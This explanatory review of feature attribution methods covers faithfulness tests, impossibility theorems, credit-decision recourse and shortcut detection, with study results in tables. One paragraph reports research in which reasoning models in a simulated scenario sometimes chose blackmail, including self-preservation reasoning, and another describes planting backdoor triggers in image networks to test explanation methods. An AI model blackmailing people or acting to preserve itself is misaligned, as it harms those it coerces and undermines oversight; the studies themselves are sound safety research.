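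SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many. It trains boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the model's output from which words are masked, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. When the researchers dropped one feature from a top-ranked interaction, the remaining group was also top-ranked more than 80% of the time. The trees do worse on interactions without this structure. A list of interactions is also harder to read than one score per word, though a negative term such as −ab can alert the analyst to repeated information.

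### Testing scores by removing or keeping text

Most tests of faithfulness for text either remove the top-ranked units, which should make the response much less probable, or keep only those units, which should preserve the response. Repeated information interferes with the first test. In the Tuesday example, deleting only the top-ranked sentence changes nothing under any ranking. A ranking that puts A and B first scores better than other rankings only when the test deletes two sentences.

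In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros. The table gives the result for keeping the top tokens minus the result for removing them, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Factual statements (Known 1000) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
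| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient × input was barely better than random on two of the three datasets. The paper's own method, in the last row, traces the answer token backward through a simplified version of the network. Attention did well here, but given the results for Phi, it may not do well on another model.

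A test can also reward the wrong property. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined two "soft" tests that treat each token's score as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps a token with a probability equal to its score and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens with that probability instead. A method with larger average scores therefore leaves more text in place in the sufficiency test, which by itself helps to preserve the output. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

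| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (blanks out one token at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (the paper's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat all six established methods in the comparison.

The proposed correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. Setting α = 0.5 changes them to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average, and preserves their order. Huang and Chan compared methods at 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets with Llama and Mistral-7B. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, and no method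 was clearly the best.

Even after the correction, random scores did better on average in the comprehensiveness test than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The methods did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not determine whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

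### When the prompt acts through the model's own reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A fact in the prompt may affect an early step, which affects a later one and finally the answer. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context mentions a person's birth in 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The log-probability of the second sentence is conditional on the first, so deleting the birth year from the context may barely change it, since the year is still in the response.

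Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect effects with a method called CAGE. It scores each generated sentence against all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, then multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products. If A is the table of direct shares, the total influence is

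Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. To continue the example with invented shares, suppose that "He is 34 years old" gets 0.8 of its score from the generated sentence about his birth and 0.2 from the user's question. The generated sentence gets 0.9 from the context and 0.1 from the question. The context's share in the age is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the question's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Direct scores alone would give the context nothing.

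Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With single deletions on the smallest Llama model, the proportion rose from 0.24 to 0.42, so more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little credit. CAGE also did better than direct scores in all 40 deletion tests on these problems.

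Its assumptions limit what the scores can show. A sentence that made the answer less likely does not get a negative score. The shares also always add up to 1, so the prompt gets full credit even for an answer that the model learned in training. ContextCite would give scores near zero in that case.

Resampling measures the effect of a reasoning step by letting the model write a different one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

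importance = KL[P(answer | different sentence) ‖ P(answer | original sentence)]

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step had the highest scores. Calculations mattered most in an older test that interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. A calculation can change the model's immediate answer, but if an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable, replacing it alone makes little difference.

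A model may also write a removed idea again later, which hides the idea's importance much as sentence B hides that of sentence A. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea no longer returns, and measure importance only in continuations without it. Their paper, *Thought Branches*, examines a simulated scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes chose blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation stopped returning after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail mattered more. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail had little effect, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated it.

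The same researchers used resampling to trace how one sentence in a prompt affects the model's answer. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 questions on which a wrong hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Deleting the hint while keeping the finished reasoning would therefore underestimate the hint's effect.

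## Whether a score tells how the output would change

People who look at an attribution often want to know what the model would do if an input were different. Many take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks, interprets a positive score the first way, saying that it "means that the feature generally increases the output of the model".

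A model with a single feature shows that both readings can fail. Let

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

with the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. The output is 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of −0.25. Someone who applies the first reading would expect a higher x to lower the output further. But the slope of this function is 1.5x − 1, which is +0.5 at the input, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to about −0.19. The function falls until x reaches 2/3 and then climbs, and at x = 1 it has not yet climbed back to its starting level. It gets there at x = 4/3, where the score is therefore 0 although the slope is 1.

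The score is a correct comparison of the model's output at the input with its output at the baseline, but it does not show how the output varies between those two points or beyond them.

### Opposite behaviours with the same scores

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem requires linearity only for models that are sums of one-feature functions. For these models, linearity means scoring each function separately, and completeness then makes each feature's score the value of its function at the input minus that function's value at the baseline.

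The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the user is asking about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that a function can take different shapes outside the neighbourhood without changing inside it. ReLU networks easily meet the second assumption because they can compute any function made of straight pieces.

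Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising x₁ a little would raise the output. The user applies some rule that turns the scores into a yes or a no. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of a yes that it guarantees for every model whose output would rise, and its specificity is the probability of a no that it guarantees for every model whose output would not. The theorem states that

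specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the scores and randomly answers yes 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0) has scores of 2 and 1. Suppose the term for x₁ stays the same above 0.9, but below 0.9 it is replaced with a straight line that reaches 5 at x₁ = 0. The term is still 2 at the input, so the score of x₁ becomes 2 − 5 = −3. If the line reaches 2 at x₁ = 0 instead, the score is 0. In both cases, raising x₁ from 1 has the same effect as in the original model.

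The scores 2 and 1 could also come from a model in which raising x₁ lowers the output. If the model's x₁ term equals −2x₁ near the input, where its value is −2, and bends so that it reaches −4 at the baseline, x₁ still scores 2. The rule receives the same numbers for this model and the original, so it returns yes with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality.

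### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers every model in the class, including ones that training may rarely produce, so a rule could fail in the worst case and still be right about most real networks. In work first released in 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues used trained models on eight datasets to test whether scores could help with practical tasks, such as finding a change that improves a prediction or recognising a feature that the output does not respond to. SHAP and integrated gradients were often little better than random guessing. Gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did better, but not dependably. These results are for networks of that period, but the theorem applies to any sufficiently rich class, including current models.

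Linear models are an exception, because their slope is the same at every input. The score of feature j is bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where x′ⱼ is the baseline value, so dividing the score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ gives the coefficient, which is the effect of a one-unit change. The sign of the score alone can still mislead. In the model 2x₁ + x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ = −1 scores −2, though raising x₁ would raise the output. If x₁ equals its baseline value, it scores 0 despite having the larger coefficient. When the baseline is the average, an applicant with an average income can get a score of zero for income from a linear model that depends heavily on it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have misread zero scores in work on clinical trials.

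Very small changes are another exception, because the gradient describes them. For a larger change, the attribution can be the better guide. In the opening example, the slope of 0.5 at x = 1 suggests that lowering x to 0 would lower the output by 0.5. The output instead rises by 0.25, which is the change that the attribution of −0.25 measures.

### Credit for features that could not change the prediction

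Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A set of features guarantees the prediction if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. If no feature can be dropped from the set without losing the guarantee, the set is an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

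Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two features that each equal 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees a prediction of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four rows are equally common, the average prediction is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0. Learning x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The only logically relevant feature for this prediction therefore scores zero. The features are independent, so correlation does not explain the result.

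An example in *Explainability is Not a Game* connects this result with the reshaping in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 or 7 for arts students, depending on whether they come from an urban household, and none for the rest. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status scores 0, the urban household 0.08 and the field of study −0.5. If the model predicts 2 and 3 activities for those arts students instead of 4 and 7, honours status scores 0.28, the largest of the three. Both models make the same predictions for honours students, but the scores change because they are calculated from averages that include the other students.

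*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gave the first examples of such cases, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. *Explainability is Not a Game* finds that Shapley values give some credit to an irrelevant feature in over 99% of the non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. None of these functions shows the pattern in the table above, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one gets credit.

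*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) then examines two decision trees published by other researchers, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. Ignoring signs, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree (19.7%) and 82 of 486 for the second (16.8%). These rates count every possible combination of values equally, so they may not match the rates among real patients. Létoffé and colleagues extend the examples to models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never changes faster than a fixed rate. These examples answer the objection that the problem arises only in models whose predictions jump.

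### Two questions about the same prediction

Critics have replied that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the table above, the Shapley values divide the 0.25 by which the prediction exceeds the average. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected prediction for someone who does not yet know x₁. The dummy axiom does not require x₂ to score zero, because x₂ changes the prediction in the rows where x₁ is 0. Sarpong and Commey support this kind of reply in general terms, arguing that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them.

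Huang and Marques-Silva respond that a feature that can neither secure nor change a prediction should get no importance for it. They link relevance to adversarial examples, here meaning altered inputs that get a different prediction. An alteration with no unnecessary changes never involves an irrelevant feature. They add that a theory with even one counterexample is not sound. This argument counts against the claim, which many users rely on, that Shapley values identify the features a prediction depends on, but not against the narrower claim that they divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction according to certain axioms.

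Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the payoff to 1 if a coalition's features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, x₁ in the table above scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that gives more weight to the top few features and equals 1 for identical rankings. The average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, and was usually below 0.55. Low agreement confirms that the two scores measure different things, but users cannot tell from it which score they should use.

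The logical payoff also discards information that users may want. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), fixing either feature alone does not guarantee an output of 3, but fixing both does. Each feature therefore gets a corrected score of one half, although a change in x₁ moves the output twice as far as the same change in x₂. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, acknowledge that a payoff of 0 or 1 is coarse. Two coalitions that both fail to guarantee the prediction get the same payoff, even if one rules out many more adversarial examples. Their alternative bases each coalition's payoff on how many it rules out.

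### Running the model on changed inputs

An analyst who can run the model can test how its output changes instead of inferring this from a score. To learn whether a higher income would change a decision, the analyst can enter several higher incomes and look at the predictions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the earlier version of Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, concludes that once the task is precisely defined, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Defining the task includes specifying which features may change, by how much, and whether others change with them.

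*Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, also recommends structured "what if" tests. The recommendation follows a simulation in which they generated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and compared the true ranking of the weights with the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, typically at only about 0.2, the median rank correlation usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of this disagreement may come from the models, since a trained model can rely on the features differently from the formula that generated the data. What-if tests would show how the trained model responds, but would not correct that difference.

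### Telling an applicant what to change

Lenders in the United States must give the "principal reasons" when they refuse someone credit. Many list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as these reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) tested whether such lists help people get a better decision by changing their own features, which is called recourse.

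A feature's responsiveness score is the share of the changes an applicant could make to it that would lead to approval. The method calculates this by listing those changes and running the model on each. For example, an applicant might be 24 years old and have three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none but refuse it with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. When changing one feature necessarily changes another, the method changes both. For instance, when it lengthens the applicant's account history, it also raises their age.

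Cheon and colleagues then trained models on three lending datasets and gave every refused applicant a list of up to four features. The results for logistic regression were:

| Dataset | Applicants who could gain approval by changing one feature | SHAP lists with at least one such feature | SHAP lists limited to changeable features | LIME lists with at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
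| Home-equity credit (heloc) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (german) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% | 8.3% |
| Consumer credit (givemecredit) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% | 34.5% |

For 77.3% of the refused applicants in the home-equity data, SHAP's list contained no feature that would change the decision by itself. For LIME, the figure was 92.7%. No method could have listed such a feature for everyone, because 36.8% of the refused applicants would have had to change several features at once and 22.2% could not have gained approval at all. The other 41% did have such a feature, but SHAP's lists included one for only a little over half of them.

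Logistic regression applies a linear formula before converting the result to a probability, so these failures can occur without the bends that Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on. A feature can account for much of the gap between an applicant and the average and still be impossible to change, or it may not be able to change enough to bring the applicant over the approval threshold. Limiting the lists to changeable features solves only the first problem.

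With more flexible models, a score also fails to show in which direction a feature must change, or by how much. One applicant in the consumer credit data was using 99% of the available credit. A boosted-tree model trained on that data would approve the application if this fell to 66%, reject it at 55%, and approve it again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could gain approval through income only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that named "income" as a reason would probably have led this person to try to earn more. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME contained even one feature that could change the decision alone and did so consistently beyond some threshold, in the direction people would expect.

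These tests sampled 500 changes for each feature and applicant. If 1% of the possible changes led to approval, the chance of missing all of them in 500 independent draws would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that few changes to that feature alone would lead to approval, though a rare change might, or a change combined with changes to other features.

Responsiveness scores also have limits as advice. The basic score counts easy and difficult changes equally and does not show how far or in which direction the applicant should change a feature, so Cheon and colleagues suggest adding thresholds where they matter. The score also concerns the lender's prediction, so a change that secures approval may not make the applicant more likely to repay. Giving reasons also has purposes other than recourse. An applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly needs to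 know that income weighed heavily in the decision, and an attribution may show this even when no realistic change in income would alter the result.

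## Whether importance scores find shortcuts and defects

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, if many photographs of horses have the same watermark, a model can label them correctly by detecting the watermark. Test accuracy usually won't reveal this, because the test images come from the same source and have the same watermark. Running the model on changed inputs would reveal it, but only if the analyst already suspects the watermark. Researchers have used attributions to find possible shortcuts, sometimes very successfully.

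Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to subtle cues from people.

### Shortcuts that a second test confirmed

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear formula to the summary. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

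Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) placed most of the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but most of the older model's on a source tag in the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

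Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model labelled it a horse.

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so the researchers also grouped them automatically by similarity. This exposed a defect in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. The software had padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network was using the padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

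In medicine, shortcuts are likely when the scans of sick and healthy patients come from different places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed earlier work and trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays collected from publications and websites, and on X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. They explained the predictions with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The resulting importance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two collections.

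To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the first image as much as the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the second as much. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

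A case involving brain scans is less clear. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks on 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of people without it. Researchers often use software to remove everything except the brain from scans before training. Trimming the scans this way raised accuracy from 71% to 82%, and LRP maps for the trimmed scans highlighted the brain's outline. The researchers then trained new networks on scans reduced to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy on the trimmed versions was still between 78% and 82%.

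The result confirms that a network can do without the contrast. The original network may still have used it, since a retrained model can compensate for missing information. It is also uncertain whether the outline is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the outline may partly reflect the disease. Tinauer and colleagues call the cues only "potentially unintended".

A shortcut can do more damage in a foundation model, because developers build many other models on it and all of them may inherit the shortcut. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined several image foundation models. They used an extension of LRP that scores pairs of regions, one from each image, to explain why a model represents two images as similar. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, represented two pictures of garbage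 trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner, while for SimCLR and Barlow Twins the similarity came from the trucks.

The researchers built a classifier for eight types of truck on top of each model. They then added a logo to every test image, so a logo no longer helped tell the types apart.

| Foundation model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a logo on every image |
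|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| CLIP after the repair | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The repair removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. The maps correctly distinguished the model with the defect from the two without it, which is better evidence for attributions than a single highlighted corner.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a model defect that isn't tied to any particular place in the image. They studied a simple factory inspection model that flags a product as faulty if its picture differs too much from pictures of flawless products. By scoring levels of detail as well as pixels, they found that the model's output depended partly on very fine detail unrelated to the faults. They then switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that smooths out such detail. This improved the picture quality,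 but the share of faulty products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures before they entered the model prevented most of the loss in performance.

### A watermark that the model had no reason to use

A confirmed shortcut shows that a map can highlight something the model relies on. It does not show how often maps highlight things that the model does not rely on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, from which they made three datasets:

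- In the class-linked dataset, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- In the balanced dataset, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- In the last dataset, there was no watermark.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each dataset, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three datasets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100. This is the percentage chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing would give 50.

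| Training data | Tested on class-linked data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked watermark | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained on the class-linked data had clearly learned the shortcut. They had the best result in the table when the watermark predicted the class and the worst when it did not.

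Next, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They applied integrated gradients, a related method called Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP with the same settings as in the horse study, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring signs. If the maps reflected what a network had learned about the watermark, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

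Instead, the ratio was around 2 for pictures with the watermark and around 1 for pictures without it, whichever data the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (measured by R²), depending on the method. In a comparison of only the class-linked and balanced networks, the training data explained 2% to 3%.

Training explained more of the variation, between 3% and 33%, in comparisons with the networks that had never seen a watermark. But these networks gave the watermark the highest importance of all, so an analyst who treated high importance as a sign of a shortcut would have been most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned it.

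The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter, a simple calculation that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network. To test whether edges or brightness mattered more, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. Networks trained on the recoded pictures performed about as well as before, but under Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for two of the three groups of networks. This is probably because these methods give little importance to pixels with values near zero, which were now the bright ones. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

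The scores may still have been right about what affected the output. The networks that had never seen a watermark did respond to it, since their result fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when it appeared on half of the pictures. A high score is harder to defend for the balanced networks, whose results the watermark hardly changed, although they may have used its pixels to subtract it from the picture underneath. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores, which could have shown whether the watermark counted as evidence for a dog. They tested only one type of network and used default settings for the attribution methods. Still, the experiment strongly suggests that a highlighted watermark, by itself, is weak evidence that a network has learned a shortcut.

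### Earlier checks with random weights and planted triggers

The resemblance to edge filters has been known since at least 2018. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer, but guided backpropagation maps did not. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled and the rank correlation with the original signed scores fell to about zero.

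In a second check, the same researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess on new images, but their integrated gradients maps still clearly showed the shape of a handwritten digit. An analyst could easily have mistaken the maps for sensible explanations.

Later work repeated the weight check on other methods and models. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that the bird also remained visible in LRP maps, and that a modified version of LRP removed much of it. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the output of every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both checks to models that locate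 objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its own image model, designed to be interpretable, change greatly when the model's weights are random.

Passing the weight check is easier than detecting a shortcut, because a trained network differs from a random one in almost everything it computes, while two trained networks may differ only in whether they use a watermark. The signed scores from integrated gradients change when the weights are randomized, but in the cat-and-dog experiment the method barely distinguished networks that had learned the shortcut from those trained on balanced data.

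A more demanding check is to plant a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one class. To find which models relied on the addition, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They labelled a model defective if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that had the addition in training, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every type of addition.

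For hand X-rays with the tag, each map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps of defective models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps of normal models scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so they also partly highlighted the tag, which those models did not use. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

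The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For defective models, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models.

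Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain information that people cannot see. For each of three planted patterns, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model had produced it. On maps from new models, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that attributions can reflect a learned shortcut, but it does not show how to find an unknown one, because the classifier was trained on many examples of models with the same defect.

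Planting triggers in a network is a test of attribution methods under conditions that should favour them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image had a certain feature. For example, a smiley-face patch made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. The paper then ran 16 attribution methods on images with such patches and compared the resulting maps with the patch's true position. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector.

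An analyst would not normally have images with the trigger, so real searches could be harder. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which could also make them easier to find than natural defects. But their benchmark has only 12 triggers, and they are unsure how much failure on it should count against a method.

### Altering the feature and testing the model again

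Attributions have led researchers to real defects that years of accuracy tests had missed, but a map may also highlight a watermark or a side marker only because it stands out visually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models rely on a watermark, and that maps highlight it for 95% of those models and 90% of the others. The maps would then highlight it for 19 models that rely on it and 72 that do not. If an analyst saw a highlighted watermark, the chance that the model relied on it would be 21%, hardly better than the 20% chance before looking at the map.

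The horse study is more convincing than this calculation suggests, because the neural network's map did not highlight the tag. But the comparison involved two very different types of model, and it was the edited photographs that settled the question. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that similar maps highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, and is suitably cautious in describing this as "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts.

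To test such a suspicion, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Remove the suspected feature from images that have it, add it to images that do not, and record how the predictions change.
2. Make edits of the same size elsewhere in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches, since any edit may affect the output.
3. Measure accuracy on data in which the feature no longer predicts the answer.
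4. If possible, repeat the measurement with a model that could not have learned the shortcut.

The cat-and-dog results show why the last step is useful. Networks trained on the class-linked watermark scored 92.3 on data like their own but 79.0 on balanced data, a loss of 13.3 points. A watermark could cause part of that loss just by covering some of the animal or looking unfamiliar. But networks trained without watermarks lost only 2.7 points between data like their own and the same balanced pictures, so these effects probably explain little of the larger loss.

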